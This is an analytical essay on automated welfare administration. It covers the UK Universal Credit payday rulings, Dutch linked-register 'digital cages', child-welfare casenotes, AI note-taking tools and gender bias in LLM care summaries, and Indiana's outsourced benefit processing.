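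*Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes the case of Danielle Johnson, a mother of one who took a job as a school dinner lady that paid £472 a month. She had claimed universal credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In 2018 that meant 28 February and, because of Easter, 29 March. Both paydays fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, and the next period, from 31 March to 29 April, had none.

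The award for a period follows from a simple formula:

Award = maximum award − 63% × (wages received in the period − work allowance)

The work allowance is the amount that parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn before their award starts to fall. For a single parent with help towards housing costs it was £192 a month in 2018. If wages are below the allowance, the computer deducts nothing. Johnson's maximum award was £953.85, which gives these results:

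| Paydays in the period | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | 63% of £280 = £176.40 | £777.45 |
| Two | £944 | 63% of £752 = £473.76 | £480.09 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £953.85 |

Her own records showed awards of about £750, about £480 and over £900 in the three kinds of period, so the formula comes close.

The low and high awards do not cancel out. A claimant receives £1,554.90 in benefit over two ordinary periods, but only £1,433.94 over a double period followed by an empty one. The difference of £120.96 is 63% of one work allowance. Two months' wages should have two allowances set against them, but the double period has only one, and the empty period has no wages to set the other against. Someone with Johnson's dates and a payday on the last day of the month had four empty periods in 2018. Losing £120.96 each time comes to £484, close to the £500 a year that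 Johnson mentioned to the court.

Some people gain from the same quirk, and neither the gain nor the loss depends on what a family needs. Revenuebenefits' *Universal credit*, a guide to the benefit, notes that two paydays in one period can leave higher earners better off. This happens because an award can't fall below zero. If one month's wages already cut the award by more than half, part of the second month's wages has nothing left to reduce, and the claimant gets a full award in the period with no payday.

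The swings harmed the four women who sued as much as the lost money did. Johnson went overdrawn and paid bank charges. Claire Woods used food banks, hesitated over a promotion because of its effect on her award, and put off a career in the National Health Service because of its payday. She worked as a secretary at a livestock auction and as a waitress, for employers whose pay dates suited her claim. Her sister, whose assessment periods ran from the 15th to the 14th, did not have this problem.

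None of the women could fix the problem on her own. Two of them asked their employers for a different payday, without success. Woods closed her claim and opened a new one, but it kept the old dates because only a gap of more than six months would have reset them. No one at the jobcentre had told them that the date of a claim could matter.

### The Johnson ruling

The DWP's barrister accepted that the outcome was arbitrary and that no policy required it. The department defended it largely on the grounds that automation saved administrative costs, let awards respond quickly to changes, and needed simple inputs. Correcting a case by hand would take an official about an hour and a half. One DWP witness thought that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million.

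The regulations say the calculation is "to be based on" the amounts received. A lower court had read this wording as leaving room for adjustments, which would have avoided the problem. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, so the rule could not require an official to work out which month each payment belonged to. Automation thus helped to determine what the law meant, and the DWP won on this point.

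The department lost on another ground. The judges held that refusing to make an exception for these claimants was irrational, in the legal sense that no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way. Lady Justice Rose pointed out that anyone can work out decades ahead when a month will end on a weekend. The department had already added to the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. Lord Justice Underhill agreed but stressed that a workable system may need clear-cut rules that are hard on some people, and that the ruling did not affect the rest of Universal Credit.

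No official had singled Johnson out. The software treated everyone with the same dates and wages alike, and the judges found no evidence that anyone had warned the minister of the problem when the DWP was designing the scheme. This supports the claim that fixed rules protect citizens from a caseworker's whims, but it doesn't show that Johnson was free in Pettit's sense. The minister had the power to change the rule, and for more than two years after Johnson went to court nothing forced the minister to use it. It took her lawsuit to protect her from the department.

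### The exception and its limits

The remedy brought some discretion back. Under rules in force since 16 November 2020, the department "may" move one of two monthly wages to a different assessment period. *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, Osborne's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, reported that staff would at first do this by hand and would rely heavily on claimants to spot the problem before the payment went out. The group had supported three of the women. The arrangement gave claimants a new task, and those who didn't understand their award statement were likely to miss out.

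The department has since automated most of this work. In *Universal Credit*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Timms (2026) says that the system identifies and corrects most double paydays, while a small number of irregular cases still need an official. This central repair spares thousands of people a separate dispute, but it mainly applied to later awards. Revenuebenefits understood that the DWP would not revisit awards from before the new rules. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a later case about the effect of the Johnson ruling, one claimant had to go to the Upper Tribunal, a higher appeal body, to have four decisions from 2020 set aside.

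The exception also covers only people paid by the calendar month. According to *37% of UC Claimants* (Morden, 2022), an MP's account of a minister's reply, this left out 37% of working claimants. Sharon Pantellerisco was one of them. She worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage as a carer for her grandmother, and her employer paid her every four weeks. Her dispute concerned the benefit cap, a ceiling on a household's benefits. The DWP lifts the cap for claimants who earn at least as much in an assessment period as someone working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage would earn in a calendar month.

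Pantellerisco worked exactly those hours, but four weeks' pay is less than a month's. The cap therefore applied in eleven periods out of twelve and cost her about £490 each time. A High Court judge found this irrational too, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). The judges reasoned that Johnson's problem had come from a quirk of bank holidays, while Pantellerisco's came from monthly assessment itself, a deliberate policy that both Houses of Parliament had approved. They also saw a real risk that treating people as having received money before they were paid would make the system less reliable.

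The distinction makes sense as a limit on what judges should decide, but it does little to help claimants, who lose money because of a payroll calendar in both cases. *A better fit*, a 2025 briefing by the charity Citizens Advice, describes a couple with a child whose award was about to drop from £900 to £100 because two four-weekly wages had fallen in one assessment period. The charity helped over 2,100 people with non-monthly wages in 2024/25. It proposes letting claimants change the dates of their assessment periods, which would give them some control without requiring an official to judge each case. Changing the dates can't remove the extra payday from a four-weekly cycle, but it might move the low award to a month when the family can better afford it.

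### What citizens prefer

Citizens' views of automation depend partly on which officials it would replace. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, studied this in a survey experiment on traffic enforcement. According to *Humans or Machines*, which appears to be an early conference version, respondents read a mock news story about a city that wanted to stop drivers from running red lights at a dangerous intersection, and compared a camera with police officers. Black respondents viewed automated enforcement more favourably, relative to the police, when the police force lacked Black officers.

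As the domination argument would predict, people with more reason to fear an official's discretion see more value in a machine that has none. The finding also suggests another remedy, which is to hire officials whom citizens trust more. But a red-light camera only has to establish one fact, and the survey measured attitudes to a hypothetical city. People might feel differently about software that calculates their rent money.

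*Heterogeneous Preferences and Asymmetric Insights for AI Use Among Welfare Claimants and Non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *Nature Communications*, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide welfare claims faster than officials but make more mistakes. The public as a whole tolerated a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept the AI.

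An agency that relied on a general opinion poll would therefore set the balance against the claimants who live with the result. Asking other people to imagine themselves as claimants may not help either, because non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would accept the trade, even when paid for accurate guesses. Claimants have good reason to care about accuracy, since a wrong refusal can leave them unable to pay the rent until it is corrected.

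## What the state records about citizens and what citizens can see

Software that applies the rules correctly can still refuse an eligible tenant if a record is wrong, for example because an employer entered wages under the wrong month. The tenant could quickly explain the mistake, but may not know that the office used that figure.

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. Officials and citizens each have information the other lacks. Claimants know more about their own lives, and officials once had to ask them or guess, as Dutch student-grant officials did with shopkeepers' incomes. Agencies now get many of these facts from employers, tax authorities and municipalities, and link the records. In Emerson's terms, this makes agencies less dependent on claimants, because truthful answers were one of the few things agencies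 needed from them.

Citizens have not gained a comparable view of the agencies that hold their records. They may not know which records an agency used, which other agencies received copies, or how an official or a program assessed them. Some agencies have secretly given claimants fraud scores. In Kersing (2026), a dissertation on welfare in Rotterdam, one citizen demands to see "everything the municipality knows", including its files and notes. The citizen also describes municipal employees arriving three at a time to check claimants' information and turning their homes upside down.

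### The digital cage

Dutch agencies take many basic facts from central registers instead of asking citizens for them again. Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, examined how this arrangement shuts some people out of public services. Their case was the civil registry, which records who lives in the country and where. Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022), who take up the term in *Dismantling Digital Cages*, define a digital cage as rigid algorithms or links between databases that create a reality of their own. The cage closes in four steps:

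1. A central register holds an entry about a person that is wrong or out of date.
2. Other agencies copy the entry automatically.
3. Each agency treats the entry as fact and acts on it, for example by ending a permit or a payment.
4. The person complains to one of these agencies. Its caseworker may see that something is wrong but has no authority to change the register.

In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about a book with the same title, Widlak (2018) tells the story of Esther, a model citizen who often went abroad for work. The Dutch registry should list only people who live in the Netherlands as residents, so someone who is away for long periods can lose that status. Esther was away too often and lost almost everything that depended on her registration, from her parking permit to her voting rights.

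The entry could even have been true. A person can be away too much to count as a resident under the registry's rule and still need somewhere to park at home. An official who handled only parking permits might have asked Esther whether she still used the car, and an election official would have asked different questions. Because the register was shared, one entry settled all of these matters without any official having to decide that Esther should lose her vote.

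Widlak also tells the story of Saskia, whose car was stolen. The government fined her for not having it inspected, and she fell into debt. Widlak argues that the way agencies exchange data has left government unable to see problems like these or correct its errors. That is plausible, because the fine would look correct to an office whose records list her as the owner of an uninspected car.

These stories show how linked records can trap people, but not how many people this affects. The same kind of link lets Dutch parents receive child benefit after a birth without applying. Most people's entries are correct, and they benefit from not having to prove the same fact repeatedly. The harm falls on the minority whose entries are wrong, and it grows with every agency that relies on the register.

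Nouws and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at a consortium of Dutch public organisations to learn how digital cages arise. The design work concentrated on the technology and neglected the values and rules that should have guided it. Whether anyone considered the system's effects on people depended on who happened to be involved. Staff also treated design as a series of steps to complete once, not something to revise after seeing the results. The organisations often overlooked remedies that changed their own procedures instead of the software. In Esther's case, the parking office could use such a remedy by keeping her permit in force while someone checked her entry.

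### Decisions that no single agency makes

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion in a system-level bureaucracy lies with the people who design an agency's software. This does not fully explain Esther's losses, because the parking system's programmers used a definition of residence that others had written without parking in mind. Inspecting either agency's code might reveal no fault.

Peeters and Widlak use the term "infrastructure-level bureaucracy" for a network of agencies whose decisions depend on the data they exchange. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (2023) applies the idea to the Dutch daycare benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and then excluded them from benefits. Other scholars have often treated this kind of exclusion as a quiet way for governments to discourage claims. Peeters and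 Widlak add that people can lose benefits because of how agencies connect their data, whether or not anyone intended it.

A later article, Widlak and Peeters's *A theory of the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, considers how data exchange affects procedural justice, decisions inside organisations and the data itself. The tenant's claim can illustrate all three effects. Suppose the tax authority estimates the tenant's income because a tax return is late. The rent office receives the figure without the reason for it, so it treats the estimate as a fact about earnings. The caseworker then refuses the claim based on another agency's judgement. The tenant could have explained the late return to the tax authority, but nobody at the rent office asks about it.

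The categories also affect how governments understand social problems. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of Peru's household targeting system, which uses administrative data to classify poverty and determine who can get social support. Cordella and Gualdi argue that such systems can change how a government defines poverty and whom it considers deserving. A family whose hardship doesn't show up in the data may therefore look less poor than it is.

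### Making a life fit the form

Citizens who expect a system to misread their data may try to change the data before they apply. Kuseyri (2026), in *Turning noise into signal*, observed this in Rotterdam libraries and neighbourhood centres, where advisers and volunteers help people with online applications. One woman, Indra, was eligible for a waiver of local taxes and had completed the form. But she had not yet paid that month's rent, so her bank balance looked unusually high. She waited a week, paid the rent, and then applied.

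Amir had lost his job soon after emergency surgery, and his family qualified for several benefits. The application required his wife's citizen service number, which she did not have because she was still waiting for an immigration decision. The authorities advised Amir to apply as a single parent and add her later. This let him complete the form, but it put false information about his household on record, and leaving his wife out might count as fraud. The couple were extremely anxious about this.

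Kuseyri compares these adjustments to data cleaning, in which researchers remove inconsistencies before an analysis. The comparison fits Indra well, since she was entitled to the waiver with or without the rent money in her account. She delayed her claim because she didn't know how the municipality would interpret one number. Amir knew what the system required but could not truthfully provide it. More transparency might have helped Indra, but Amir needed a form that allowed for a wife without a number, or an official who could process the claim without one.

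### Power in the case file

Child welfare agencies keep long written accounts of families, whereas registers hold short entries. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, analysed 9,719 casenotes about 310 families at an agency in the American Midwest. Most of the notes came from a team that helps parents get their children back. Staff there spent about half their time on documentation, which they shared with the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge. But caseworkers wrote it, and the court relied on it to decide whether a child could go home.

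Saxena and colleagues measured power using a list of 1,737 verbs that imply either that one party has power over another or that the two are equal. Software identified who did what to whom in each sentence and raised or lowered each party's score. If a mother "refused" to speak to a caseworker, her score went up and the caseworker's went down. The results varied with how often the family had dealt with the agency.

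| Contacts with the agency | Highest score | Second highest | Position of agency staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Birth parents | Foster parents | Lowest of the adults |
| 11–40 | Foster parents | Agency staff | Second |
| More than 40 | Foster parents | Birth parents | Lowest of the adults |

Emerson's theory offers a good explanation for the foster parents' scores. Good foster homes are scarce, especially for children with high needs, and moving children between homes harms them further. The agency therefore depends on foster parents and has reason to keep them happy. Birth parents, by contrast, can't go to another agency to get their children back.

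The birth parents' high scores are less convincing evidence of power. A mother who refuses to talk gains points for it, though a recorded refusal may count against her in court. The method also credited a child with power for demanding juice. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect structural power and that the notes leave out families' own accounts. They consider it unsuitable for notes by investigators, who have more power over what goes into the file. The scores measure how caseworkers portray the daily dealings between these people, not who can keep a child.

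Saxena, Moon and colleagues' second study of casenotes found parents in a much weaker position than the first did. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) found that caseworkers watched parents too closely and that parents lacked a say in decisions. Both studies can be right, because a father may win an argument about visiting times and still have no influence over the court's timetable. Under a 1997 federal law, states must move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the previous 22 months in foster care.

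The 2023 study also warns against using language-processing software on casenotes, for instance to predict maltreatment, because the notes contain biases. A program trained on them would learn what caseworkers chose to write about families, and might treat it as an accurate description of those families.

### Language models as note-takers

Since then, language models have begun to write the notes. A social worker records a conversation, and the tool transcribes it and drafts a summary or an assessment. The social worker is supposed to correct the draft before copying it into the case system. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 British local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

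The case for these tools starts with how little time social workers spend with the people they help, around 20% of the working week according to Parker. Some interviewees said the tools had halved the time they spent writing documents, while others said they saved two or three minutes at a time. One used the time saved to ask children about school, beyond the contact the law required. Several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes.

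The largest claimed saving comes from a Scottish council. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, reported in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that a pilot of an AI transcription tool had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. Before the council adopted the tool, its children and families staff had been working nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. The pilot figure relies partly on staff reports, and Morgan had not yet repeated the council's original study of how staff spent their time. Staff had also chosen whether to use the tool. The council had trained 1,100 people, and about 300 used it regularly.

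Morgan also said that the notes had become more detailed and accurate. This matters to adults who were in care as children. They sometimes ask for their files, and a thin file may be their only explanation of why officials moved them from one home to another. Fuller notes would reduce the asymmetry between them and officials, provided the extra detail is true.

One social worker in the Ada Lovelace study found that an automated draft described suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed the passage before it reached the official record. Others found wrong names, or a draft that focused on pets or the weather when the important point was that a child's parents were fighting at home. Another called the language a tool used about children in her care "horrific" and spent a long time rewriting it. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation, adds in its summary of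 the study that the tools had trouble with accents and dialects. People who already struggle to make officials understand them may therefore get the worst records.

The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found wrong drug names and diagnoses in NHS notes written by automated scribes (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). The health service was using 27 of these products, none of them regulated as a medical device.

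No one knows how often false statements get into social care files. Councils mostly measure hours saved and assessments completed. None of the social workers interviewed thought errors remained in their own notes, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. Some checked a draft in two minutes, while others spent so long going through it line by line that they saved no time.

The most important comparison is with the notes that tired people type from memory in the evening, which also contain mistakes and omissions. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records that are at least as good. The Ada Lovelace interviews cannot show whether this is true, because they collected examples of errors rather than error rates.

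### What a summary can leave out

A social worker who was in the room has a good chance of noticing if the tool invents suicidal thoughts. A change of emphasis is harder to spot, especially when the tool summarises an old file that nobody has time to read in full. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for such changes using real descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority.

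Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, made two versions of each description, one about a woman and one about a man, with everything else the same. After removing cases where the swap made no sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, 617 pairs remained. Four language models summarised both versions at six different lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. The test applies a standard called counterfactual fairness. In simplified form, it requires that:

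Probability of a given summary if the record describes a woman = probability of the same summary if the record describes a man

Two summaries can differ in wording without differing in substance, so Rickman compared their tone and how often particular words and themes appeared across the whole set. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes, but Google's Gemma did, using terms for physical health about 5% more often and terms for mental health about 8% more often for men than for women. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of the 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men.

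Some of the paired summaries could plausibly lead to different care. Gemma's summary for one 84-year-old man listed a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the same record was about a woman, the summary described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's summary referred to these as "health complications".

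The problem with Gemma's summaries of women was mostly omission, not invented diagnoses. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary mentioned a condition missing from the original. Each sentence in a summary that leaves things out might be true, so a social worker who checked only for false statements would approve it.

The study did not test whether social workers gave women less care as a result, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression. The records were only 200 to 500 words long. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024 and the other two dated from 2019, so newer models have since overtaken all four. Llama 3's result shows that the bias is avoidable. But a council can choose a less biased model only if it tests for bias, and LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social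 care* notes that it was unclear which models councils were using. Parker found that councils had no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias.

Without a summary, the file may go unread. Care records can span decades, and Rickman cites cases in which people suffered avoidable harm because staff had missed important details in them. A summary that mentions a serious fall could prevent such harm, but one that reduces the fall to "healthcare needs", as Gemma did for a woman with a fractured neck bone, could make it more likely.

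### Who gets the time and who checks the record

Citizens benefit from the hours saved only if officials spend some of them on visits or on checking notes. Most social workers in the Ada Lovelace study could decide how to use the time, though one team leader expected that managers might later raise caseloads. Morgan insisted that the tool in Dumfries and Galloway was not there to cut costs. By contrast, Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that Worcestershire County Council in England could use an AI tool to help replace the jobs it is cutting. If that happens, the remaining staff may have less time to find the tool's mistakes.

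People who deal with social services seem to care a lot about that check. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another a tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary, and in a third the tool took the notes but the text mentioned no check. Jed Meers of the University of York, who presented the results at the CELCIS webinar, said that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the text did not mention a check. When it did, carers rated the tool above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

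The carers judged a short description and could not tell from it whether the check took two minutes or an hour. Real clients may consent to the recording on the understanding that a professional will review the result, but they too cannot know how carefully. Consent itself is uncertain for some clients. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers about children who disliked the device because it reminded them of police interviews, and some social workers said they would not use one with a person who had paranoia.

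Councils still set different rules for AI tools in social care, with some banning them from statutory assessments and others encouraging their use there. Britain's Department for Education published guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), on 20 November, but it is non-statutory and creates no new legal duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-written records to be clearly labelled, so a judge or parent would at least know to read them with more care.

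The person a summary describes took part in the conversation and could often identify what the summary had left out, which a label would not reveal. Councils could therefore show people the draft while they still remember what they said. Some people, such as those with advanced dementia, would need a relative or an advocate to read it for them. Checking drafts would also take up some of the time the tool had saved.

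## Work that moves from the office to the citizen

Many clients already do paperwork that caseworkers once did for them, and checking a draft summary would add another task. Software can add to this work or remove most of it, depending on how an agency uses it.

### What a claim costs the claimant

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, American scholars of public policy, divided the difficulty of getting and keeping a benefit into three kinds of cost. A tenant who applies online meets all of them:

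- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, who qualifies and how to claim. The tenant has to work out from a help page whether the cousin who shares the flat counts as a member of the household.
- Compliance costs are the effort of meeting the requirements. The tenant creates an account, proves their identity, photographs the lease and three months of payslips, and starts again when the website rejects the files.
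- Psychological costs are stigma, stress and loss of control. The tenant ticks a box accepting that a false statement is a crime, then waits without knowing whether anyone has read the claim.

Herd and Moynihan argued that such burdens are often a political choice.

A tenant who claims online saves a bus journey and a morning in a waiting room, but has nobody to ask when something is unclear. Kersing cites a 2014 American study in which claimants found online applications easier and more convenient, but also impersonal and often inadequate for complicated circumstances.

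Economists disagree about whom these burdens keep out. In the simplest model, a person applies if:

Value of the benefit > learning costs + compliance costs + psychological costs

One school of thought expects a tedious form to direct money to those who need it most, because better-off people won't give up a day for a small grant. The other expects the neediest to drop out, because illness, little schooling or the strain of poverty makes the form harder for them to complete. The model is compatible with both views, since need can make the benefit both more valuable and harder to claim.

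### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) tests these predictions on a reform in Indiana. Before the reform, each family had a local caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the forms. The governor, Mitch Daniels, blamed the welfare system for errors, fraud, waste and poor service. State officials also worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited fraud. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications and renewals remotely.

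About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres. Claimants applied online or by phone, and their cases went into a computerised queue, so someone who rang twice spoke to two different people. Because state officials still made the final decision on eligibility, the case offers evidence about remote processing and the loss of personal help, but little about software that decides claims.

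IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so claimants had to resubmit documents that the office already held on paper. By early 2009, nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. Staff often treated a mistake or a missing paper as a refusal to cooperate, and their letters did not explain what was wrong. Some staff who had fallen behind recommended denying applications just to make their work look timely. One woman lost her benefits after missing her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had rung the call centre to explain.

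The system reached the counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. By then 59 of the 92 counties, with 48% of the caseload, had changed over. Wu and Meyer could therefore compare them with the rest, using welfare records on nearly 3 million recipients that they linked to federal tax data. Their method, called difference-in-differences, is in essence a subtraction:

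Effect = change in enrolment in the IBM counties − change in enrolment in the other counties

If enrolment fell by 4% in the first group and rose by 6% in the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 10%. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, including the recession that began during the rollout. It works only if enrolment would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. That is uncertain because the state did not choose the counties at random, and the IBM counties were poorer and more rural.

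Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties because they were too different from the others for a fair comparison. Among the rest, enrolment had moved in parallel for five years before the change, and unemployment continued to move in parallel afterwards. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed no significant effect. These checks make it hard to blame the losses on the local economy.

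### Why renewals did the damage

A year after the change, enrolment in the IBM counties was lower than it would otherwise have been, by 15% in SNAP (food aid), 24% in TANF (cash for poor families with children) and 4% in Medicaid (health insurance). New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, but the number of people who left differed.

| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
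| How often recipients renew | Every 6 months, and they report all income changes | Every 6 to 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Effect on enrolment after one year | −24% | −15% | −4% |
| Rise in the share leaving each month, in percentage points | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.04, not statistically significant |
| Effect six years after the rollout | None | −3%, not statistically significant | −2% |

To renew a benefit, which Wu and Meyer call recertification, a recipient fills in a form listing changes in income and household, sends documents and sometimes has another interview. Each renewal is a chance for the office to lose a paper or for the recipient to miss a call. If every renewal carries the same risk, then:

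Chance of keeping the benefit = (1 − risk that a renewal fails) ^ number of renewals

If a family has a one in ten risk of losing its benefit at each renewal, it has a 90% chance of keeping the benefit through the year with one renewal and an 81% chance with two.

TANF families are also poorer than typical Medicaid recipients, so they might have coped worse with any system. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who received all three benefits just before the change. Over three years, the IBM system reduced these people's TANF enrolment by 11.5% and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, but hardly affected their Medicaid enrolment. They dealt with the same call centres for all three benefits, which suggests that the programmes' renewal procedures caused the difference. Medicaid recipients may also have had more help, because hospitals and clinics have a financial reason to keep patients insured.

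The extra departures from TANF came from cases that included an adult. Adults had to meet work requirements and often had wages to report, while cases covering only children involved little verification.

### Who lost out, and for how long

Both schools of economists were partly right. In the IBM counties, people newly joining SNAP had incomes 8.9% lower over the three years before the rollout than new recipients would have had without the new system. They were also more likely to be disabled, so the system had mainly deterred better-off applicants. But the people leaving SNAP were also poorer, with incomes 7.9% lower, and more likely to be disabled, so at renewal the system removed people in greater need. Results for TANF and Medicaid pointed the same way but were less precise.

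Wu and Meyer explain this by the mix of people at each stage. Applicants include many who need help only briefly and may decide that the form isn't worth the trouble. People still enrolled at renewal are more likely to have lasting problems, which also make the paperwork harder. An average over all recipients hides this difference between the stages. It shows the remaining SNAP recipients as slightly poorer than before, as if the burden had screened out less needy people.

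Evidence from Indiana bears on whether the poorest claimants give up first, a question Barnes and Henly found unsettled. The poorest claimants there were more likely to lose out at renewal than at application. Not all of those who lost out had given up, since people who want to keep a benefit can still lose it when a call centre mislays their papers.

The burden may also have kept out some people who did not qualify. The share of Indiana's SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply after 2008 relative to the national share. A government might accept a difficult application process if it excluded enough ineligible people with little harm to others. Wu and Meyer doubt that Indiana's system met this standard, because the people it wrongly excluded were concentrated among the needy.

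TANF enrolment recovered completely within six years, probably because time limits meant that most of the original recipients would have left by then anyway. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system. The Medicaid effect is less certain than the others, because it was no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer accounted for whole groups of counties changing over together. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes the SNAP loss as lasting too, but the paper's estimate of 3% could be due to chance. The strongest findings are the large early losses in SNAP and TANF.

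### Thief or toddler

Enrolment records show who lost a benefit, but not how people tried to keep it. *Thief or Toddler* (2025), a chapter of Kersing's dissertation, is based on interviews with 17 unemployed Dutch benefit recipients and seven people who represent or help them, as well as a recipient's book and nine letters from municipalities. Few recipients were willing to talk, because the childcare benefits scandal had made them afraid.

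Claimants first filled in online forms about their income, possessions, living situation, past work and health problems. They mostly spent their first conversation with a work coach checking and correcting the answers. After that, they had little personal contact and dealt mainly with more forms and automatic letters. Kersing calls the municipalities' constant demand for information "data hunger". One recipient felt that the more information you gave the municipality, the more it asked for and the more it could use against you.

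Recipients who held information back felt that officials treated them like thieves. Letters announcing a re-examination warned of fines but often failed to say what was missing. One official asked a recipient to log in to their bank account during an appointment and went through the statements. When recipients asked for information, they felt that officials treated them like toddlers. One who wanted to see all the information the municipality held was told to choose a department, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what each department has.

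Kersing identified four tactics that recipients use in response:

- Pleasing means giving the municipality everything it might want. Some recipients brought a bag of medicines and doctors' letters to appointments to prove that they could not work.
- Fighting means questioning each request, handing over only what is strictly necessary and demanding agreements in writing.
- Withdrawing means avoiding contact and leaving few traces. Some recipients paid in cash so that officials could not comment on their spending.
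- Calling in helpers means getting a professional to ask instead. A budget coach who had rung the municipality both as a coach and as a mother found that officials took the mother less seriously.

Each tactic has drawbacks. Pleasing adds paperwork and gives the office still more information. Fighting takes knowledge and stamina, and a recipient who withdraws may look as if they have something to hide. Calling in helpers gives the recipient a second source of information and an ally whom the office respects. It therefore comes closest to what Emerson meant by rebalancing an unequal relation, although the municipality still controls the money.

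It is harder to say how much of this is due to software, because officials searched homes and threatened claimants with sanctions long before they had data systems, and the study had no comparison group dealing with a paper-based office. The software's effect is clearer in the "personas", or typical profiles, into which some municipalities sort recipients. The profile affects how often someone sees a work coach and what help they get. Officials called those furthest from a job "the granite block" and put little effort into helping them, but people in this group still had to supply information to keep their benefits.

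### When self-service is the only service

Using a website to get help stops being optional once the office closes or sends visitors back to the website. Tampere University's *Digital skills won't save us if the problems stem from infrastructures* summarises a 2026 study of Finnish employment services by Jaana Parviainen and colleagues. The designers, IT managers, civil servants and politicians they interviewed mainly saw the platforms as administrative tools for collecting data and reducing the need for costly face-to-face service.

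The researchers concluded that jobseekers are "almost compelled" to use self-service. The experts they interviewed recognised that some groups, including certain migrants, can hardly use it without help. Jobseekers without online banking credentials may be unable to log in, and those who share credentials with a helper take a security risk they may not recognise. Those who log in have to describe their skills by ticking boxes that may not fit. Better digital skills would not remove these obstacles. The researchers did not interview jobseekers, so they cannot say how many get stuck, but the experts had little reason to exaggerate faults in their own services.

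Much of the help that offices used to give now comes from people who are neither paid nor trained to give it. *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States* (Saikkonen and Choroszewicz, 2025) reviews several studies of these helpers. Dutch adults with low literacy often turn to relatives or neighbours they trust, while others go to the library. *Directing Digital Citizenship* (Rebergen, Swart and Broersma, 2025) examines the librarians who help citizens deal with the digital welfare state. Dutch libraries offered computer support, but the librarians had no training in the welfare system, so they could help someone log in but not tell them which benefit to claim. This frustrated visitors and distressed the librarians.

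American states have also passed on the work. According to Wu and Meyer, when Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004, it asked thousands of community organisations with little money or training to provide computers and help with cases. This allowed the state to reduce its welfare staff. Some of what it saved was therefore a cost to churches, charities and families that would not appear in an agency's accounts.

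A nephew who fills in the form for his aunt learns about her income, debts and illnesses. She also comes to depend on his patience, though she may depend less on the caseworker's.

### When the state does the paperwork

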